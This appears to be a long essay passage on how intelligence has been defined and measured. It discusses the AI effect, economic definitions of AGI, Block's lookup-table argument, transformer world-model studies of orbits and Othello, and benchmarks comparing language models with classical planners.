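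John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in 1997 for a different reason. He had wanted chess programs to reveal how people think, and he regretted that their designers had settled for winning by brute force. Someone who judges intelligence by results can object only that Deep Blue got results in just one game, not that it won by brute force.

### Cheap prediction

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue in *Prediction Machines* (2018) that recent progress in AI amounts to a fall in the price of prediction. They define prediction as using the information one has to produce information one lacks, which includes recognising a face as well as forecasting sales. When the price of coffee falls, people drink more coffee and less tea, and buy more cream and sugar. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb similarly expect cheap machine prediction to make human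 prediction less valuable and whatever goes with prediction more valuable.

Prediction goes with judgement, by which they mean working out how much each possible outcome matters. Suppose a bank's software gives a card payment a 10% chance of being fraudulent. If a fraud would cost the bank $200 and blocking an honest customer would cost it $10 in lost goodwill, allowing the payment has an expected cost of $20 and blocking it has an expected cost of $9, so the bank should block it. But if blocking an honest customer would cost $50, blocking has an expected cost of $45, and the bank should allow the payment. The prediction is the same in both cases, so the bank also has to judge how much offending an honest customer matters.

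Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call prediction a critical component of intelligence and say that the new AI provides this component rather than intelligence itself. Their analysis raises a difficulty for the view that ideas of intelligence simply follow economic value. On that view, if prediction is becoming cheap and judgement scarce, people should now be starting to equate intelligence with judgement, as Weizenbaum wanted them to, and fewer should be defining it in terms of prediction.

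### Two opposite claims

People often say that machines have changed what "intelligence" means, which can mean either of two things. The first is that people stop calling a skill intelligent once machines have it. This is known as the "AI effect", and the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The second is that people redefine intelligence as whatever machines do well. Machines' success at forecasting should make people think less of forecasting as a sign of intelligence if the first claim is right, and more of it if the second is.

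| Episode | Claim it supports | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation after de Prony | AI effect | It lost standing before machines were common |
| Victorian logic machines | AI effect | One critic had set a condition in advance |
| Cybernetics and means-ends analysis | Redefinition | The machines did not yet work very well |
| Chess after Deep Blue | AI effect | People learned that chess needs fewer abilities than they had thought |
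| Chatbots since 2022 | Both | Different people reacted in opposite ways |

Bullock's *Charles Babbage and the Emergence of Automated Reason* describes the Victorian episode. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian engineer who wrote about the Analytical Engine in 1842, held that it could calculate but not reason, unless someone found a way to turn the rules of reasoning into algebra. George Boole soon did so, and the economist Stanley Jevons built a "logical piano" that drew conclusions from premises. Jevons then thought the real mystery was how we know which terms can be substituted for each other, such as "London" and "the capital of England". In 1880 the logician John Venn divided logical work into four steps: stating the problem in logical language, preparing it for the engine, combining the premises and interpreting the result. He thought a machine could help only with combining the premises.

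Jevons and Venn were right about the machines of their day, which couldn't do the other steps. The AI effect sometimes accurately reflects what machines still can't do. It becomes unreasonable when people deny that a machine has done something difficult just because they now understand how the machine did it.

The case for redefinition is weaker for the early period than it first seems. Wiener's gun predictor was a disappointment, and the General Problem Solver could handle only small puzzles, so people were modelling the mind on what they hoped machines would do. Ideas about the mind also shaped the design of machines. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that each brain cell performs a simple logical operation, and John von Neumann used their paper as a guide to building computers out of electronic switches. Computers still work this way, although neuroscientists soon found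 that brain cells don't.

Clearer evidence of redefinition comes from recent years. In 2023 two prominent AI researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, wrote that large language models had already achieved the most important parts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They acknowledged that the models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig didn't explain why these abilities matter less than translating or writing code, which the models did well.

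Other people reacted in the opposite way. In experiments by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than other participants did. This supports something like the AI effect, though the participants were rating what makes us human rather than what makes us intelligent.

Both claims can be true of different people. But someone who uses whichever claim fits the case has a theory that no evidence could refute, because a machine's success would confirm it whether people then valued the skill more or less. To be testable, the theory must specify whose opinion will change and in which direction. A plausible version is that people who build or sell machines tend to rate a skill more highly once machines can do it, while people who take pride in the skill tend to discount the machines' success. AI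 researchers' growing enthusiasm for prediction fits the first half of this version, and would be surprising if the AI effect were universal.

### Whose work and whose values?

More political critics think economic interests have influenced both what people count as intelligence and how much they admire it. In *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli begins with what he calls Babbage's "labour theory of the machine", which holds that a new machine imitates and replaces an existing division of labour, as the Difference Engine imitated de Prony's hairdressers.

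Dividing up work also saves money. Babbage observed that a needle-maker who can earn ten shillings (120 pence) a day shouldn't spend his time turning a wheel, which someone else will do for six pence a day. If nine tenths of the work is turning the wheel, hiring someone else for that part cuts the cost of a day's work from 120 pence to about 17. The employer therefore has good reason to divide a job into simple parts, and once the parts are simple enough, a machine can do them. Pasquinelli concludes that machine intelligence "mirrors, embodies and amplifies" the intelligence of many people working together.

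This fits de Prony and Babbage very well, but it doesn't fit the *Nautical Almanac*. Its office divided one man's job of calculating the Moon's transits among six or seven people because it had bought machines. Calculating machines didn't always imitate workers' methods either. One kind multiplied by treating numbers as polynomials in powers of ten, which nobody does in their head. Deep Blue's search didn't copy any division of labour among chess players.

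Even where Pasquinelli is right, his point is about who should get the credit. Chollet credits a chess program's skill to its programmers, and Pasquinelli would also credit the generations of players whose games the programmers studied. We may still want to know how well the program plans. But if we want to know whether the program is more intelligent than a person, it seems unfair to compare what thousands of people put into it with what one person can do alone.

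In *Histories of artificial intelligence*, Ali, Dick and colleagues likewise place AI in a history of management that they trace to the sixteenth century. They suggest that AI's definitions of intelligence narrow what counts as knowledge, leaving out the knowledge of marginalised groups in particular. Nurses and farmers plan and predict all the time, though planning as Newell and Simon described it, with a set goal and a list of permitted actions, resembles an official's work more than theirs. If tests leave out what nurses and farmers know, testers can add questions about when a fever will break or which field will flood.

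*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) is about the use of intelligence to rank people. Aristotle argued that those who lacked reason were slaves by nature, and European empires later used claims about mental inferiority to justify conquest. Binet devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905 to find children who needed special teaching, but American psychologists who supported eugenics turned it into a way of ranking everyone. In the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits, and in 1923 Carl Brigham used the results to argue that northern Europeans were more intelligent than southern Europeans and Black Americans. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

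Cave says this history doesn't discredit the whole science of measuring intelligence, but he thinks it still affects how people talk about AI. For example, some well-known scientists have written that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, which leaves out industriousness, kindness and courage. He also suggests that affluent white men are the loudest voices warning about superintelligence because intelligence has long served to justify their position. This is a hypothesis, and surveys could check whether such men are more worried than other people. If they are, their fears might still be justified. Having a lot to lose may explain why they worry more, but judging whether the danger is real requires evidence about AI itself.

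Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the most general criticism. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Anyone who defines it has to decide which kinds of behaviour are desirable. They don't regard this as a flaw, since people can legitimately disagree about what is worth building, but they object when researchers present such decisions as purely technical.

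People who hold this view are right that values enter into the measure, because somebody has to decide which questions to ask and how much each task counts. But once those choices are made, the results aren't a matter of opinion. A flood forecaster's score, for example, depends on how well the forecasts match where flooding occurs.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to treating intelligence as only a means to given ends. They worry that this definition encourages companies to build machines that pursue their designers' goals and can't question those goals, when we might prefer machines that could disagree about what is worth doing. But we could keep the definition and ask for machines with good judgement as well as intelligence.

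### Work that somebody will pay for

Some definitions of AGI explicitly include economic value. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested testing whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

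Unlike chess, these tests cover a wide range of practical work. They require plenty of prediction and planning, but they don't measure either directly. A system could also pass Suleyman's test by luck. A gambler who starts with $100,000 and plays a fair game until he has either $1 million or nothing will reach $1 million one time in ten. If a hundred companies each entered a system that only gambled in this way, about ten would pass.

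The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, calls OpenAI's definition of AGI a "bait-and-switch". Researchers used to define AGI by its equivalence with the human mind, she says, and OpenAI has replaced this with equivalence in the labour market. In her view, this removes everything that nobody pays for from the definition of intelligence. She asks whether people are any less intelligent when they spend the day on things with no market price.

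OpenAI could reply that it was defining a kind of machine and said nothing about what makes people intelligent. That would be a fair answer to the charge that the definition reduces people to their jobs. But Vallor also thinks the idea spreads. She reports that if you tell an audience that ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of language, somebody is likely to answer, quite seriously, "But so are we." That answer is an example of what the redefinition claim describes, though she gives no evidence of how common the attitude is or whether OpenAI's definition helped cause it.

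Prices are also a bad guide to how much intelligence work requires. Economists usually count it as economically valuable work when a nanny plans a child's week, notices that he is getting ill and talks him out of a tantrum, but not when a father does the same for his own son. The father has to predict and plan just as well as the nanny.

Prices also change when machines take over work. Suppose there are ten kinds of work, each worth $100 billion a year, and machines become better than people at six of them. The machines now lead in 60% of the work by value, so they count as AGI under OpenAI's definition. Competition then cuts the price of those six kinds of work to a tenth. They are now worth $60 billion together, while the other four are still worth $400 billion. Machines now lead in only 13% of the work by value, so they no longer count as AGI, even though they haven't become worse at anything.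 This builds an AI effect into the definition, because work counts for less once machines have made it cheaper. OpenAI could avoid this by fixing prices at a certain date, but somebody would have to choose the date.

### What the origin of a measure can show

Pascal and Fermat worked out much of the early theory of probability to settle a question about gambling. That origin doesn't make the theory false or useful only to gamblers. Similarly, even if researchers came to think of intelligence as prediction because they needed to shoot down bombers, they may still have been right.

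The origin of a measure matters more if people would have chosen the measure whether or not it was accurate. Suppose a drug company picks, from twenty ways of measuring recovery, the one on which its drug does best. The measure may be excellent, but the company's choice is no evidence of that, and we would want some other reason to trust it.

The army tests show how knowing a measure's origins can help. One question asked whether Crisco was a medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food. Americans knew it as a cooking fat, but a recent immigrant might never have heard of it. The question is bad because it tests familiarity with American groceries, and it would be equally bad if the psychologists had had good motives. Their prejudices explain why so few looked for the fault.

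There are good reasons to trust prediction and planning as measures of intelligence that don't depend on what engineers or employers value. Aristotle described cleverness as skill at reaching a chosen end more than two thousand years before Babbage, and he reported that people credited animals with practical wisdom for showing foresight. The psychologist Robert Serpell found that the Chewa people of rural Zambia include cleverness in their idea of intelligence, though they also expect an intelligent child to be responsible enough to send on an errand. The more accurate forecasters in the Good Judgment Project also did better on tests of reasoning. The idea that intelligence includes foresight and finding means to ends is therefore older than automation. Automation may well have encouraged people to think that intelligence consists only of these abilities, but the views of Aristotle and the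 Chewa suggest that this isn't the only natural way to think of it.

The suspicion is better founded about the choice of tests. A company that sells software for programmers has a reason to treat programming as the best sign of general intelligence, and a task with a definite answer is easier to score than a conversation with a frightened patient. Testers could check whether such choices have distorted the results by adding the kinds of forecasting and planning that critics say they neglect, such as arranging care for an elderly parent or settling a quarrel between neighbours. The narrower tests were good enough if the same machines and people still come out ahead, but if the order changes, the tests had been measuring how well machines do the work that is easiest to sell or to score.

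## Whether accurate prediction shows understanding

Even if a machine did better than everyone else on tests that included all the neglected kinds of forecasting, some people would still doubt that it understood what it was predicting. They think a system could forecast floods or quarrels from patterns in the data without grasping how rivers or people work. Others think good enough predictions require understanding, because eventually the only way to keep getting the answers right is to work out what produces them.

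A definition of intelligence as accurate prediction already covers understanding if the second group is right, but if the first group is right, it leaves out something that most people would consider central to intelligence.

### The Babylonian astronomers

Astronomers in Babylonia watched the planets, the Moon and the stars every night for centuries. Gray (2009), in *A Study of Babylonian Goal-Year Planetary Astronomy*, examines one of the methods they developed from these records. Venus goes through five cycles of appearing and disappearing in almost exactly eight years, so they forecast its behavior by looking up what it had done eight years earlier. For Saturn they went back 59 years. From about 450 BC they also calculated tables by arithmetic. In one scheme, the distance the Sun travels in a month increases by a fixed amount each month until it reaches a maximum, then decreases by a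 fixed amount each month.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued in *Foresight and Understanding* (1961) that forecasting and understanding are different achievements. The Babylonians could forecast eclipses without any theory of what an eclipse was, while the early Greek philosophers of Ionia had theories but could forecast very little. One of them, Anaximander, thought that the Sun was fire showing through a hole in a hollow wheel, and that an eclipse happened when something blocked the hole. Toulmin added that Darwin's theory explains a great deal about species, though nobody has used it to forecast the arrival of a new one.

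Science 2.0's *prediction vs understanding* quotes *The Fabric of the Heavens*, in which Toulmin and June Goodfield wrote that the Babylonians' work made eclipses predictable but "no more intelligible than before". People could think of the planets however they liked and still get the same forecasts.

The Babylonians may have had theories that they didn't write on these tablets, just as the British had a theory of gravity that an archaeologist couldn't learn from the *Nautical Almanac* alone. Toulmin's argument requires only that the forecasts didn't depend on a theory, and the surviving instructions support this. The historian Rochberg (2018) finds it hard to call the Babylonian schemes models in the modern sense, because it isn't clear what their numbers represent in the world. She also asks whether access to the phenomena might be all we want from a model, and the schemes did very well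 by that standard.

It is harder to say what the Babylonians lacked, but one answer is a theory that, like Newton's, could deal with questions nobody had asked when it was devised. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to work out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unknown planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of that position. The Babylonian methods could only have shown that Uranus was in the wrong place. This is a better answer than "intelligibility", because Leibniz and Huygens complained that Newton's gravity, which acts across empty space, was unintelligible too.

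Someone who equates intelligence with prediction can correctly reply that Neptune's position was also predicted. This makes the dispute easier to resolve, because we can ask whether predicting one kind of thing very well guarantees the ability to predict other things with the same causes, and the Babylonians show that it doesn't.

### Block's table of replies

An almanac is a table of answers that someone else has worked out. Ned Block's enormous lookup table is an extreme version of this. Block used it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to attack the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he meant the ability to think or reason at all, not how clever one person is compared with another.

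He imagined a large team of programmers who list every conversation that someone could type in an hour in which one side's contributions make sense. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

1. A person types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
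3. The person types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

Such a machine would always reply sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. The machine only talks, but we could build a predictor the same way, by storing a set of probabilities for every possible series of observations.

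Block argues that we already care about how someone produces a good performance, so he hasn't simply given "intelligent" a new meaning, as one might object. His example is Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's move in his game against the second, then copies the second's answer in his game against the first. Once we find this out, we no longer take his play as evidence that he is a genius. Block would still call Martians intelligent if they processed information very differently from us, as long as they didn't do it by looking up someone else's answers.

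The most natural reply is that nobody could build the table. Block assumes roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. He points out that the programmers could save space by storing a single reply to each thing the person might say. But if the person speaks 50 times, there are still 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, and the branches outnumber the atoms by the person's sixth remark.

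Block says the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He also considers amending that claim to say that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without the search for a reply growing exponentially. The amendment is based on the views of Newell and Simon, who thought that the task of intelligence was to prevent such growth. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system.

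I think both sides are right, about different questions.

Defining thinking as the ability to reply sensibly fails if even one possible machine could reply sensibly without thinking, because a definition has to hold in every possible case. Sensible replies could still serve as a measure of thinking, since a measure only has to work on systems that could exist. No real machine could sustain a long and varied conversation by looking up whole conversations, so one that succeeds must be exploiting regularities instead.

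That other way may not involve understanding. Block's second example is a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and so types whatever you would type. He doubts that it would be intelligent, but this example is less convincing than the toaster example, since the simulation would have to reproduce every step of your reasoning. More realistically, a system might rely on thousands of rules of thumb that work well on familiar cases, with no general theory behind them.

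### World models

AI researchers usually put the question in terms of "world models", internal representations of how some part of the world works that can be used to answer questions beyond what the next observation will be. Usage varies a good deal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people have applied the term to learned simulators and video generators, among other things, and that one can even regard a rule for choosing actions as containing an implicit model.

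*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model precisely enough to test for one. The definition has two parts, a set of possible states and a rule that maps each series of observations to a state. In the board game Othello, the state is the position of the pieces, so two games that reach the same position by different moves are in the same state. For a planet and its sun, the state is their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A system that has learned the world model should treat two series of observations alike if they lead to the same state.

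### A transformer that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for falling apples and the tides. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a machine that learned to predict like Kepler would also learn something like Newton's theory.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded where everything was at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. To turn positions into symbols, they cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share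 of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

To find out what else the transformer had learned, Vafa and colleagues tested how it generalised from very little data. If you ask people to continue a graph from three points, some will draw a straight line and others a curve, and their choice shows what they assumed. The researchers made 100 small sets of examples, each based on a different simple function of the Newtonian state. They trained a copy of the transformer a little further on each set, then compared its answers on other orbits with those of an "oracle", a simple program given the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar ones.

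They also tested it on force directly. They gave the transformer the orbits in our own solar system, with the correct gravitational force at 1% of the points, and had it predict the force at the rest. Its predictions were poor, while the oracle's were good. Then they trained it to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of solar systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For the transformer, the search found a different formula in each of five samples. Here are three of them:

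| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Two of these don't include distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave the oracle's predictions to the same search, it found Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues say only that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The strange formulas don't show that it was calculating cosines of cosines, because a search that has to fit a formula to bad predictions will return an odd one, and a different one for another sample.

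The test may also have been unfair for a more serious reason. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so even Newton could hardly have worked out the mass from the positions, and without it he couldn't have calculated the strength of the force. The oracle had the masses from the start. But in the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces for each planet, which removes most of this problem, and the predictions were still poor. They also ran a version with two bodies of similar mass, where the masses can be worked out from the orbits, and gave the transformer two correct answers for each orbit. The search then produced m₁/eʳ, which correctly falls with distance but isn't Newton's law.

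Vafa and colleagues' results on Othello suggest an explanation. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, and about 90% or more of each network's top predictions were legal moves. But the networks were bad at using the position of the pieces to learn new tasks. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often drew an incorrect board with the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept the information it needed to predict the next move and lost much of the rest. Networks that did better on the test of generalisation were also better at learning new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces, so the test seems to measure something useful.

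### Ellipses and forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that Vafa and colleagues made Newton's theory needlessly hard to learn. One problem was that the transformer represented each of the 7,000 bins by a list of 768 numbers that were random at first, so it started with no information about which bins were next to each other.

In principle, the transformer could learn the order of the bins from the data, but Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned it only roughly. The best linear estimate of the coordinates from its internal numbers had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A system that doesn't accurately represent a planet's distance from the sun can't calculate a force that depends on that distance. In a simpler experiment with points moving back and forth along a line, doubling the number of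 bins made the unexplained share of the variation about 2.5 times as large. Offsetting this would have required about 2.2 times as much data.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that this was because errors accumulate. When a transformer predicts a long stretch of an orbit, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random errors to the past positions during training, so that the transformer learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every amount of training data they tested.

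The transformer still didn't arrive at Newton's theory, and this time the reason was that it could see too much. Its "context", the stretch of past positions available for each prediction, was 100 positions long. In Newton's theory, two are enough. Over a short time step Δt, to a good approximation:

next position = 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A planet that has moved from 10 to 9 along some line would reach 8 after the same amount of time again if nothing pulled on it, so any difference from 8 is due to the force. Someone who has only two positions needs to know the force to predict the third, but with a hundred positions they can fit an ellipse and continue the curve without knowing the force.

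Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different contexts and checked how well certain quantities could be read from the numbers inside each one. The quantities for ellipses included the length and width of the orbit, and those for forces were the strength of the pull and its two components.

| Context | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
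| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The same kind of network learned to represent orbits in Kepler's way or in Newton's, depending on how many past positions it was given. The network with the longer context also made more accurate predictions, because the errors in a hundred positions largely cancel out. With only two positions, slight errors give a poor estimate of a planet's speed and direction.

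This is good evidence that the failure Vafa and colleagues found was not inevitable, but weaker evidence that the transformer with the short context understood gravity. Every orbit in the new data went round a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Reading off quantities also has a limit, as Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out, because a network can contain information without using it. That is less of a worry here, because there is hardly any other way to predict accurately from two positions. But Liu and colleagues had to know what to look for, and the network never produced an explicit law.

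The choice of two positions also came from people who already knew Newton's mechanics. In 2023, other researchers had recovered the law of gravity with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. Liu and colleagues built in only the assumption that the near future depends on the very recent past. That assumption is useful in many sciences, so it is fairer to call it a hint than an answer, but Newton did not have that hint.

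### What accuracy leaves open

Of Liu and colleagues' transformers, the one that fits ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the one that represents forces. No scoring rule could have shown which transformer used which method, because scoring rules use only forecasts and outcomes. Two systems can also be about equally accurate for different reasons. Accuracy on familiar cases therefore doesn't establish what a system has understood, and a slightly more accurate system may even understand less.

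Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model. They speculate that only a system that has found the underlying mechanism can handle situations very unlike its training data.

One could test how a transformer predicts orbits by giving it the positions of a spacecraft that briefly fires its engine and moves to a longer orbit around the sun. A transformer that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions will use many from before the engine fired, and will continue the wrong curve. One that works from the last two positions should be right again almost immediately, so it should do better here even though the first predicts better on undisturbed orbits. If the training data included many such manoeuvres, training would encourage even a transformer with a long context to give most weight to the latest positions.

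### Whether more varied cases would close the gap

The spacecraft example suggests that we could detect understanding by testing prediction on more varied cases, rather than simply on more cases. Vafa and colleagues used ten million solar systems, but for each one their transformer only had to predict where everything would be next. Asking it about forces revealed far more than another ten million orbits would have. Their method resembles Chollet's, since they measured what the transformer could learn from a few examples.

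Questions about what would happen if someone intervened are an especially good test of whether a forecaster understands what they predict. The Science 2.0 post asks whether we need to understand why a genetic variant raises the risk of cancer if we can already predict that it does. Perhaps we don't need to in order to decide whom to screen, but we do need to know something about causes to decide how to treat people. Yellow fingers are a fairly good sign that someone is at risk of lung cancer, because smokers have them, but cleaning the fingers won't lower the risk. A forecaster who has only observed people could have a perfect record of predicting who gets cancer and still be wrong about which treatments would prevent it.

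*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does nearly as well as possible on a varied enough set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof shows how to extract this model from the agent's choices.

Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door, and we want to know how likely the agent takes this to be. We give it a goal it can reach in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pulls, or press a green button and then have the door open more than k times. If it presses green for every k up to 69 and red from 70 onwards, it acts as though the door opens about 70% of the time. With enough tests like this, we can recover the probability of every result of every action. The better the agent does, and the more complicated the goals it can reach, the more accurate the recovered model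 must be.

The original proof assumed that the agent sees everything relevant and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions and showed that even somewhat less capable agents must contain a world model.

The theorem closes much of the gap. An agent can't succeed at a wide range of goals while being badly wrong about what its actions will do. But "contain" here means only that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices. That would also be true of a version of Block's machine with a table that stored an action for every goal and situation. The theorem alone therefore doesn't answer Block. We also need the point that the variety of cases would make such a table impossibly large.

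Two systems could pass even the most varied test of prediction and still work differently inside. Physicists can calculate an orbit from forces, as Newton did, or use the principle of least action, which determines the whole path at once without using forces. Both methods predict the same orbits, including how an orbit would change if a spacecraft fired its engine or the sun lost half its mass. We might not find forces in the internal numbers of a machine that used least action, but it would be odd to say that it understood orbits less well.

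## How general the planning and forecasting of AI systems is

A system could look up its answers in a table unless the questions are varied enough to make such a table impossible, so it matters how many kinds of planning and forecasting today's AI systems can do. Until about 2024, language models did badly even on small planning problems. On some tests they now plan about as well as the best specialised programs, and systems built on them forecast elections, epidemics and oil prices about as well as professional forecasters.

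### A delivery written as a planning problem

Researchers who test planning usually write each problem in a formal language. Suppose a truck and a package are in Paris and the package has to get to London. The description lists what is true at the start, what must be true at the end, and what each action requires and changes:

| Action | What it requires | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The truck and the package are in the same city | The package is on the truck |
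| Drive | A road connects the truck's city to another | The truck is in the other city |
| Unload | The package is on the truck | The package is in the truck's city |

A plan for moving a package from Paris to London by truck is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. A program called a validator checks the plan one step at a time, so nobody has to judge whether it looks sensible. If the plan has the truck drive off before loading, the validator rejects it at the second step, because the truck is in London and the package is still in Paris.

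Larger problems are much harder. With three trucks, ten packages and 20 cities, each truck can be in any of the 20 cities, and each package can be in any city or on any truck, which gives it 23 possible places. That makes 20³ × 23¹⁰ arrangements, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. Specialised programs called classical planners handle this by estimating which arrangements are closest to the goal and exploring those first.

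Between 2022 and 2024, several studies found that language models could not plan reliably. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues gave models problems from Blocksworld, in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The models often failed with only three to five blocks, and failed on almost all the problems when the researchers disguised the names of the actions. The researchers concluded that language models can't plan but can help other programs plan.

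The first improvements came partly from better ways of using the models. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues had models from October 2024 check each step of their own plans and try again if they found a mistake (*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, 2025). This raised the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on the small Blocksworld problems from 49.8% to 89.3%. On problems that involved delivering up to eight packages between four cities, the same method raised the score only from 18.9% to 32.8%. Classical planners could handle much larger problems than these.

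### Language models against classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test, and they later added results for models released in 2026. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains, or types of problem. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks, and some problems had plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each language model got one attempt and couldn't run code or use other tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem on an ordinary processor. A validator checked the language models' plans, and any valid plan counted, however long.

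Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems. Scorpion Maidu, which had won a section of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234, more than any other classical planner in the test. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-4.1, released less than four months before GPT-5, had solved 20, and the older GPT-3.5 had solved none. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 did so much better than the earlier models because OpenAI had trained it specifically for problems that require reasoning.

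They then replaced every name in the problems with a random string of characters. This makes no difference to a classical planner, which uses only a problem's formal structure, but a language model can no longer draw on what it learned about trucks and roads in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, while GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 and GPT-4.1 solved none.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names disguised | Did Gemini recognise the disguised domain? |
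|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
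| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | |

The last column comes from Gemini's written reasoning. In four domains, the model regularly identified the well-known problem behind the disguise. For instance, it might recognize Sokoban from a description of something pushing other things around a grid. It could then have used what it had read about Sokoban, so the disguise didn't fully test its ability to reason from the structure alone.

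Recognition can't explain most of Gemini's success, though. The disguise reduced its total by seven both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134). If Gemini had been relying mainly on remembered solutions, it should have lost far more in the domains it didn't recognise.

Gemini's narrow overall win is less impressive, because it depends on the choice of domains. Gemini solved fewer problems than Scorpion Maidu in lifts, rovers, box-pushing and package delivery, and only about half as many in rovers. It made up for this mainly in the sandwich and spanner domains, where the same short routine works repeatedly. If the test had left out either of those domains, Scorpion Maidu would have won. Classical planners also have different strengths. Running all three in the test and accepting any valid plan would have solved at least 253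 problems, more than Gemini did.

Gemini also needed far more computing power than the classical planners, which typically solve a problem in seconds on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-R1, another language model in the test, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of specialised memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time even when they solve as many problems as the planners. Yudkowsky once proposed dividing ability by resources, and by that measure the classical planners score far higher.

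Many of the models' plans were probably wasteful. In Blocksworld, Gemini often took every stack apart and built the required ones from scratch, even if some blocks were already in the right place. This approach is valid, but Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

A classical planner can't begin until someone has written the problem in its formal language, which is a lot of work for a problem like arranging a family holiday. Bohnet and colleagues point out that trips and meetings are often easier for language models than for classical planners, because people describe them in ordinary words and leave things out. For someone who wants help with both a holiday and a warehouse, the language model is therefore the more general planner, even though it is worse than a classical planner at some warehouse problems.

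### Tasks that take people hours

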